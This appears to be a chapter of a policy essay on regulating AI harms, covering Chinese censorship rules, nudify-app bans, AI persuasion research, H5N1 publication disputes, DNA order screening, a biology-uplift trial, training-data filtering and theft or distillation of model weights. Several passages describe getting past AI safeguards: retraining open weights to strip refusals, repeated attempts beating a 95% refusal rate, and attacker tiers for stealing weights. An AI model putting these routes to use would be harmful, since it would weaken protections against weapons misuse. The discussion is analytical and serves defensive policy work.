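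AI models can refuse political questions for reasons other than political control. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compares answers about political figures in several languages. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others, and two Russian models refused very often in Russian. But Google's Gemini also refused often, because of its safety filters, and some apparent refusals came from models that lacked information about the politician.

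The restrictions also do not bind people abroad who have the weights. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer the forbidden questions and published the new version.

### What the Chinese rules can reduce

The list of 31 risks combines political control with protections that many countries would recognise. Eight come under socialist core values, including subversion and harm to the national image, but also terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and most of the rest concern business, privacy, reputation and health. In a note on an earlier draft, CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes internationally recognised risks, such as leaks of personal data, from the rules on Chinese politics and history. Zou and Zhang, two legal and media scholars, likewise say that the Interim Measures focus particularly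 on the safety of information content.

The rules may well reduce insults, privacy violations and harmful advice to people in distress, though there is little public evidence of how much. The list does not name biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, but its general item on content that other laws prohibit would cover some weapons advice and help with fraud.

The pass marks suit political control better than they suit weapons. A government that wants to shape public opinion can tolerate a few forbidden answers, because most people will never see them. For a recipe for a nerve agent, one answer may be enough. If a model refuses each attempt with a probability of 95%, the chance that a user gets at least one answer in n attempts is

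P = 1 − 0.95^n.

If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 51% after 14 attempts and 92% after 50. Real attempts are not independent, and the company may suspend the user before one succeeds, but a determined person can open another account.

The rules have also not prevented Chinese AI from becoming more capable. Since they took effect in August 2023, Chinese models have stayed only months behind American ones. A model that will not discuss Tiananmen can still search software for weaknesses, so the rules give a rival state no reason to feel safer.

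### Sexual images of real people

Narrow bans can at least target a harm that nearly everyone recognises. "Nudify" apps, for example, use AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a realistic nude. *Can the EU stop 'nudification' apps?* (Batista Cabanas, 2026) dates their rise to 2017 and reports more than 705 million downloads of deepfake pornography apps worldwide.

In late December 2025 the social network X added picture editing to its chatbot Grok, and users began publicly using it to undress women and girls in photos. They made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 22,000 that involved children, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, write that European investigations of X began almost immediately. Several countries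 restricted access to X, and the company announced limits on the tool, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026). Techdirt reports that police arrested several people for making child abuse images with Grok, in some cases after X had reported them.

#### The Take It Down Act

Donald Trump signed the American law, the Take It Down Act, in May 2025, before the Grok scandal. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. Since 19 May 2026 platforms have also had to remove such images, and known copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $53,088 per violation.

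The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal rule. The FTC (2026) wrote to 15 large companies before the deadline, and Newsroom America reports that the agency had warned a dozen websites by the following day.

The law's definitions are narrow. National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) explains that an AI-made image counts only if a reasonable viewer could not tell it from a real one, and that an ordinary swimsuit photo would probably not count as intimate. Many Grok images showed people in bikinis, so the law might not cover them. A victim also has to find the image before she can ask for its removal, and by then other people may have saved it.

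#### The European ban

The European Union went further and banned the tools. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the final vote, companies may not sell systems that make child sexual abuse material or show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activities without consent. General image tools may stay on the market if they have adequate safeguards. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

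On that day, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudify apps, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. But when the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation tested ten nudify websites, nine were still online, according to Krone's *KI-Deepfakes* (2026). The ten had received about 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. None refused the researchers' AI-generated test photo, and five produced a nude free of charge.

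These results show how much work regulators have, but they come from the first days of the ban, which is too early to conclude that enforcement has failed. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed a regulator 15 months after the deadline, and that eleven other countries had only temporary ones. Soares (2026), in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, adds that many national authorities lacked the legal powers they would need.

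#### Apps that come back

App stores already had rules against "nudify" apps. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found more than 100 of them in the Apple and Google stores. Each company removed more than two dozen after hearing of the findings, according to the group's *Dangerous by Design*. By April the group had found more, and Apple removed another 15 and Google seven. Android Authority's *Apple and Google reportedly point users to 'nudify' apps despite banning them* (2026) puts the April count at 18 apps at Apple and 20 at Google, with 483 million downloads between them.

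Advertising follows the same pattern. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* reports that 5,909 of the ads, more than half, were for websites or publishers its journalists had already flagged to Meta, so those ads would have been easy to catch.

Removing apps one at a time does not work well when sellers can return under another name or move to a website. But the sellers depend on a few large companies. All ten sites in the Agora test used Cloudflare, eight let people log in with a Google account, and at least five took payment through services such as Visa, Mastercard or PayPal. Regulators would probably achieve more by pressing these companies than by pursuing each site. Neither approach affects someone who runs an open-weight image model at home.

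Whether a ban "works" is therefore too coarse a question here. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes the law professor Philipp Hacker, who expects the European rules to make such images harder to create and to push large companies towards better safeguards. That may be enough to protect a schoolgirl whose classmates would use only a free app on their phones.

### Persuasion with nothing to filter

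Content rules do little when the harm comes from lawful speech. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Oxford and Britain's AI Security Institute, reports four experiments on how well AI changes people's minds. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. Other participants chatted about something unrelated, as a baseline. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the topics and were paid to prepare.

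| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

*Effects compared with the baseline conversation.*

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

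The AI won largely because it could say more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its replies to match, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The total number of factual claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were very bad at noticing false claims.

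Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants had also agreed to take part, and the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, much longer than most people would give a political message. The results therefore do not show that AI can swing an election. But a campaign could repeat such conversations cheaply just before people vote, when the effect would not need to last.

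A filter would have caught little, because an argument for a tax policy or a children's charity is lawful and often contains only true claims. Fact-checking would remove some false claims, but a model could still overwhelm people with accurate ones. Labels may not help much either, since earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues did not find that labelling messages as AI-generated made them less persuasive. Limiting the length and speed of replies would address the apparent cause more directly, but it would also make chatbots less useful for ordinary work, and a campaign running its own model could ignore the limit.

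### The free-speech objection

Critics of content rules worry that governments will use them against opponents. The Chinese standard calls for a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, updated weekly, and an official can add a dissident's name as easily as the name of a poison. Even a narrow law can suppress lawful speech. A platform with 48 hours to judge a complaint may delete a satirical picture rather than risk a fine. While Congress was considering the Take It Down Act, Trump said he would use it himself because nobody was treated worse online than he was.

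Supporters reply that a rule against faking a nude of an identifiable person is very different from a rule against harming the national image. The American act excludes matters of public concern, and the European ban leaves out fictional characters and certain artistic, cartoon and medical uses. People can read these limits, and courts can enforce them. Such a ban may also protect speech. In *Ergänzung in der KI-Verordnung*, a brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argue that sexual deepfakes silence women in public life, although they also want the ban to be narrowly targeted.

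The reply is convincing only where people can challenge a wrong decision. European law requires platforms to give users a way to complain when their posts are removed. The Take It Down Act has no similar requirement, so someone whose lawful picture is removed after a false report depends on the platform to choose to restore it.

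## The bird flu papers and the screening of DNA orders

Limits on publication are easier to justify when a scientific paper might help someone start a pandemic. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to omit parts of papers on bird flu, but it changed its mind three months later. Governments have since put more effort into controlling which experiments receive public money and who can buy synthetic DNA. These controls matter more if AI can give beginners knowledge that once took years of training.

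### Two papers on H5N1

H5N1 is an influenza virus that kills large numbers of birds and occasionally infects people. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, writes that more than half of the few people known to have caught it had died, but it did not spread from person to person. Health officials feared it might mutate and begin to do so.

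In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which researchers often use to study human flu. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* reports that Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison had got similar results, and that the US government had funded both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

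American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that could only give advice, to review the papers. In December 2011 the board voted unanimously to recommend that the journals leave out the information needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the members thought that the possible benefits, such as better vaccines and better monitoring of wild birds, did not justify the risk of misuse. The board still wanted the full papers to be available to researchers and health officials with a good reason to see them. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* points out that there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results once scientists had submitted them to a journal.

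In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause and ended it after a year.

Meanwhile, the plan to leave out the details was failing. In February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization in Geneva and called for full publication. Kawaoka and Fouchier revised their papers, adding information on how easily the altered viruses spread, and the US government asked the board to review them again. In March the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

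The board had come to think the research was less dangerous than it first seemed, but it also had a practical reason for its decision. Ken Berns, one of its members, explains in *One Study, Two Paths* that no international system existed for sending the details to the people who needed them, and that no agency was willing to set one up. Governments could keep nuclear research secret in their own laboratories with vetted staff, but the people who watch for new flu strains work in hospitals, farms and universities all over the world.

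The Dutch government also tried to control Fouchier's paper, telling him that European rules on dual-use exports required a licence before he could send the manuscript to an American journal. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. His employer challenged the requirement in court, and in 2013 a Dutch court agreed with the government that the exemption for basic research did not cover the paper. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether the paper had needed a licence, because Fouchier already had one.

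*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The dispute had kept the methods out of print for about half a year, but the main finding was already public because Fouchier had announced it in Malta before the board saw either paper. The dispute also drew worldwide attention to the two technical papers, much as the government's lawsuit had done with the *Progressive* article on hydrogen bombs.

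### Controlling the research instead

By the time a journal receives a paper, several people already know the result. Officials can avoid this problem by reviewing experiments before they begin. In March 2012 the US government introduced extra reviews for federally funded work with any of 15 dangerous germs and toxins if the work was likely to have any of seven effects, such as making a germ spread more easily.

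Stricter rules for H5N1 followed in February 2013. Officials above the funding agency had to check each proposal against seven criteria. Epstein thinks the most important is that the altered virus must be one that nature could produce. Otherwise, the experiment creates a danger that would probably never have existed, to study a disease that nobody was likely to catch.

In 2014 American government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax bacteria by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. These accidents led the White House in October to stop funding experiments that could make influenza and two other respiratory viruses, SARS and MERS, more dangerous to mammals. The pause lasted until December 2017, when new review rules replaced it. Another policy followed in 2024. Epstein criticises it for leaving out the criterion about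 what nature could produce.

The present policy, dating from July 2026, ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which broadly means work that could make a germ or toxin more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat, with serious consequences for society. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that the policy can apply to any biological agent, whereas earlier policies relied mainly on lists. Institutions must assess all their life science research for such risks. Those that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

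Microbiologists worry that the definition is too broad. The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, says the policy will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer would rather spend money on safer laboratories and training. The objection is plausible, because scientists often have to study how a virus evades treatment before they can improve the treatment. How much research the policy stops will depend on how strictly officials interpret it.

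All these rules depend on federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. A government working group is considering how to cover private research. The rules also don't cover terrorists or foreign laboratories that take no American money.

### Why DNA suppliers are a chokepoint

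In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history of DNA screening with this experiment. The experiment meant that locking up samples of a virus was no longer enough to keep it from people who should not have it. The genetic sequences of dangerous viruses are essentially long strings of letters in public databases, and no one can withdraw the ones that scientists have already published.

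But somebody still has to turn a genetic sequence into molecules. Most laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialised companies, which can refuse orders. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) explains that Sentinel Bio, which funds work on preventing pandemics, regards these companies as an outstanding chokepoint. Screening orders leaves scientists free to publish and read what they like, and it works the same way whether a customer got the idea from a journal, a colleague or a chatbot.

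Even so, DNA suppliers are a much weaker chokepoint than the makers of AI chips. One Taiwanese company makes nearly all the best chips. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 DNA suppliers worldwide, and outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of them. Others may screen without saying so, and the largest suppliers handle far more orders than the smallest, so the share of DNA orders that are screened is probably higher than the share of suppliers known to screen.

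Screening starts with software that compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, employees check who the customer is, where they work and what the DNA is for. The company then fills, delays or refuses the order. A match alone doesn't prove bad intentions, since a vaccine researcher may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. According to ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, guidance from the US health department also asks resellers to make these checks, because the person who places an order is not always the person who will use the DNA.

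Many of the larger companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to follow a common screening procedure. Jason Gammack, whose own company makes synthetic DNA, calls this "largely an honor system". He explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money and delays some orders, so a competitor that skips it may win the customer. Companies have also kept separate lists of worrying sequences, so one may accept an order that another would refuse. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* proposes a shared screening tool and common standards to reduce this problem.

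Researchers reported in 2025 that screening software had missed some harmful proteins redesigned by AI, and that its makers had since updated it.

### Who has to screen in 2026

The US government's first guidance on screening, published in 2010, was voluntary. In 2024 the Biden administration decided that laboratories with federal funding should buy only from companies that screen. This was due to start in April 2025, but in May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days, a task that took them 18 months.

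The new policy appeared on 5 November 2026 and will apply in full from October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Certified suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, with software approved by NIST, the US standards agency. The first stage of the 2024 rules would have covered only stretches of at least 200 nucleotides.

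The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New ones must run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will set the standards, maintain a common list of worrying sequences, and test suppliers by trying to get past their checks. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole university.

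These changes improve on a system in which companies largely vouched for themselves, but the policy leaves out many buyers and sellers. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy from anyone. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening, and one that also has federally funded customers need not screen its private orders. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report (王, 2026), Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about dangerous orders that a buyer splits among several suppliers, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have enough money for its new work.

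Congress could close the domestic gap. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would have the Commerce Department require all suppliers to screen orders, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), and the House has a similar bill. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June asking Congress to act. Such a law is easy for them to support because it would put no limits on their own models, but DNA companies, which would bear the cost, also want it.

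An American law would still leave most of the world's suppliers free to set their own rules. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says about 34% of suppliers are in China, and suggests adding screening to the two countries' talks on AI. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, think foreign companies might adopt American standards to keep American customers. That would work better for large exporters than for small companies with only local buyers.

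Sentinel Bio has set targets for 2030 that show how far screening could reasonably go. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders, and 90% to recognise worrying sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applied only to suppliers that screen, a supplier chosen at random would stop a dangerous order about 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). A determined buyer could then try another supplier, so refusing orders is not enough. Reporting them to the authorities may matter as much, because a report of a failed attempt can start a police investigation.

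### How much AI helps a beginner

Good answers about biology do not necessarily make someone competent in a laboratory. The Decoder reports that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of whether such knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work.

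The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the ordinary internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that does not cause disease, and nobody taught the participants how to do them.

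The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not have reliably detected a moderate benefit or harm.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

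The same analysis gives a factor of 1.32 for the three central tasks together, with an upper limit of 2.35. Applying this factor to the internet group's 6.6% success rate would raise it to about 9%, or about 15% at the upper limit. Most beginners would still have failed, but if many people tried, even a small increase in the success rate would mean that more people could do the work.

The participants' experience helps explain the result. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes when they had to work out the right sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

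The trial may understate the danger because it tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones may make fewer of those mistakes. The participants also worked alone, and the results are weak evidence about trained biologists, who might get more out of the same answers. But the trial may also overstate the danger, because the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and a store of materials. An attacker would have to find both without attracting attention, which screening is meant to keep difficult.

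### Removing dangerous biology from training data

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning the dangerous material. Usually they instead train a finished model to refuse certain questions, but this leaves the knowledge in its weights. If the model is open-weight, users can recover that knowledge by removing the refusals.

O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the alternative by filtering documents related to biological threats out of the training data. They then trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights (small by current standards), and compared them with a model trained on unfiltered data. According to the summary in The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, the filtered models did little better than guessing on test questions about dangerous biology, while their general abilities stayed about the same. Filtering added less than 1%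 to the computing power needed for training.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of the kind of text that had been removed. The models still did much worse than the unfiltered one. Filtering therefore has a considerable advantage over refusals, because an attacker would need a large collection of suitable documents and the skill to train a model on them.

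The protection is weaker when a user gives the model the missing documents or the model finds them with a search tool, because it can still use them. No defence that the researchers tested withstood extra training combined with supplied documents. Filtering therefore works best for knowledge that is hard to find, and it cannot undo decades of open publication. More capable models might also use the ordinary biology that remains to work out some of what the filter removed, and tests on small models cannot rule this out.

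Even if filtering does not reduce general abilities, a model that knows little about dangerous viruses will be less useful to people developing treatments for them. Developers could offer an unfiltered model to approved laboratories, but they would then have to protect its weights from theft. Filtering also works only if every developer of a capable open-weight model chooses to do it.

### Detection, vaccines and clean air

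At present, the difficulty of laboratory work and of obtaining materials probably prevents more harm than any control on information. DNA screening seems the most useful deliberate measure because it can stop an order whatever the customer has read. Better AI could gradually reduce the need for skill, so preventing harm would depend more on screening. Gronvall points out that people can also alter DNA without ordering it, and suppliers' checks would not prevent an accident in an approved laboratory.

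She therefore calls screening one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals. These defences limit the harm when prevention fails and also help against natural outbreaks.

Early detection is valuable because infections multiply. If cases double every four days, health officials who notice an outbreak 12 days sooner will face an eighth as many cases. Laboratories can look for unusual genetic material in sewage or in samples from hospital patients, which may reveal a new disease before doctors recognise a pattern. A warning helps only if somebody acts on it, and places that cannot afford regular testing will get warnings late.

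Vaccines take longer. Companies began designing COVID-19 vaccines within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and regulators first approved the leading Western ones about 11 months later. That was very fast for a vaccine but too late for the people who died in 2020. Preparing factories in advance and developing vaccines that work against whole families of viruses could shorten the wait. Vaccine research requires scientists to share information about dangerous viruses, so broad secrecy would slow down one of the best defences.

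Cleaner indoor air can help from the first day of an outbreak, because it does not depend on knowing which germ is spreading. Ventilation and filters remove some of the particles that carry airborne diseases. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others. If cleaner air prevented 40% of infections and a vaccine prevented half of the rest, each person would infect 0.9 others on average (3 × 0.6 × 0.5), and the outbreak would shrink. Neither measure would be enough by itself in this example. Air filters do little against diseases that spread by touch or through food. Improving the air in most schools, offices and hospitals would also take years, so their owners would have to start long before an outbreak.

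## Theft, copying and open release of AI models

A developer can refuse dangerous requests and close suspicious accounts only while its model runs on computers it controls. It loses that control if someone steals the weights or if it publishes them. A competitor can also train its own model on the model's answers, which produces a weaker imitation but doesn't require breaking into the developer's systems.

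### Stealing the weights

The best-known guide to preventing theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of leading AI companies. Weights are worth stealing because they contain the result of expensive development. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. To run stolen weights, a thief would need only computers and the model's architecture (the layout of its network), which the thief might be able to work out from the weights.

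Weights are easier to guard than most secrets because the files are large. A frontier model takes up terabytes, so a developer can slow theft by capping how much data leaves the computers that store it. At 100 megabytes an hour, copying two terabytes would take 20,000 hours, or more than two years. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to use such limits.

Methods are much harder to protect than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an engineer can give away a valuable technique in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. A company that protects its weights perfectly may still lose the knowledge a rival needs to train a similar model.

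#### Five levels of security

RAND sorts attackers into five groups by the people, time and money they can commit to one operation. It defines a security level for each group, and a company at that level would probably stop those attackers and any weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough limit of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
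| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading cyber powers | 100 experts, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

RAND's report lists 38 ways to obtain a model's weights, from tricking an employee to a military takeover. The chance of success can vary greatly with the attacker. In an example from the report's summary, an amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software around a model, while the most capable states have more than an 80% chance.

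Some of the recommended measures are ordinary good practice, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, letting fewer people use them and paying outsiders to attempt a break-in. RAND thought in 2024 that developers could adopt these within a year, though few had done so. The top levels require much more, including isolating the weights from outside networks and checking suppliers for tampered hardware and software. Some measures against the most capable states did not yet exist in usable form. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft set of requirements for level five, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known.

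Isolating a model also conflicts with selling it. A developer can keep an unreleased model on machines with no internet connection, but paying customers expect a released one to be available at all times. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, adds that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, has since proposed a national effort to reach level five, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

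Protecting AI models from Chinese spies would revive the dispute over fortified data centres, because the same defences would also keep Chinese saboteurs from damaging the models.

#### The ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three. The newspaper relied on two unnamed sources, and Reuters could not independently confirm the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If the ratings are right, the companies can probably keep out most criminals but not a determined intelligence service.

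Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither had fully reached level three. She wants the government to help by sharing classified threat assessments. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* gives the fullest account. It also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, who thinks the government should require the companies to do more.

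Anthropic's own statements support the general picture better than the unnamed sources do. In an August risk report, the company said its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders or states using advanced methods, and that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level. In its reply to the *Financial Times*, Anthropic called the problem one of national security that companies and governments have to solve together. OpenAI replied that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, as Protothema reports.

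OpenAI tightened its security after DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. Babel's *OpenAI посилює безпеку, щоб захиститися від шпигунства з боку Китаю*, a Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* article, describes fingerprint locks, offline computers, and a rule that nothing may connect to the internet without specific approval. Employees working on a secret model had to check that colleagues belonged to the same project before discussing it in a shared office.

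Anthropic has gone further and delayed pre-training of its next model, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, from November 2026 to January 2027. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027* reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a precaution and said no particular breach had caused it. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems. According to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, the company moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The reasons for the delay included protection against theft, safety research and better ways to detect misuse.

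A six-week delay is about a fifth of the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones on average. If the delay prevents the theft of a new model, it gives up much less of that lead than the theft would, because a thief with the weights would close the whole gap for that generation at once. But only Anthropic is delayed, so a less careful American competitor gains six weeks on it.

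#### Known thefts

Ynet notes that the *Financial Times* article contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen a model from either company. In 2024 RAND knew of one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked. The clearer case was Meta's LLaMA, which appeared on a public forum in March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving researchers access. The second was a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

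Both leaks followed from the developer's decision to give copies to outsiders, and neither seems to have involved hackers breaking into its computers. Spies have been interested in AI companies, though. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese firms, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. The case involved technical documents he had taken, not the weights of a frontier model.

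The small number of known cases is only weak evidence that thefts are rare. As SecurityWeek explains, a skilled attacker can copy weights without changing the original, so a theft may go unnoticed. A state that had obtained a rival's model would also have good reason to use it quietly.

#### Why one careless developer matters

Several companies train models of similar ability, and a thief needs to succeed against only one of them. Suppose that n developers each face a yearly chance p of losing their weights. Over T years, the chance of at least one theft is

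P = 1 − (1 − p)^(nT).

If five developers each had a 5% chance per year of having a model stolen, each would have an 86% chance of avoiding theft for three years (0.95^3), but the chance of at least one theft among the five would be about 54% (1 − 0.95^15). The 5% is invented, because nobody knows the real figure.

| Yearly chance of theft | At least one theft in three years |
|---|---|
| 1% at all five developers | 14% |
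| 5% at all five | 54% |
| 10% at all five | 79% |
| 1% at four, 20% at the fifth | 55% |

*Invented inputs. The calculation assumes that thefts are independent of one another.*

As the last row shows, careful security at four companies helps little if the fifth is careless. Money spent on security at the least secure developer would reduce the risk far more than the same money spent at the most secure. But no company has a commercial reason to pay for a competitor's security, which is a good argument for a legal minimum standard.

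The independence assumption probably makes the total too high for a given p. All five companies may use the same software or chips, so one newly discovered flaw could expose them all. If the thefts were perfectly correlated, the chance of any theft with p at 5% would be only 14%, but every model would then be stolen at once. The calculation also treats all thefts as equally harmful. A rival state with large data centres could run thousands of copies of a stolen model, while a criminal gang might struggle to run one well.

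### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The answers can show how the strong model divides a problem into steps or corrects its mistakes, which the new model would otherwise take much longer to learn. Companies do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The American agencies that complain about Chinese distillation call it a legitimate and useful research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. The agencies object to companies using it on competitors' models without permission.

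#### The American accusations

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mainly Chinese actors of using tens of thousands of accounts to copy American models on an industrial scale. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes his memo. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint warning that named the companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

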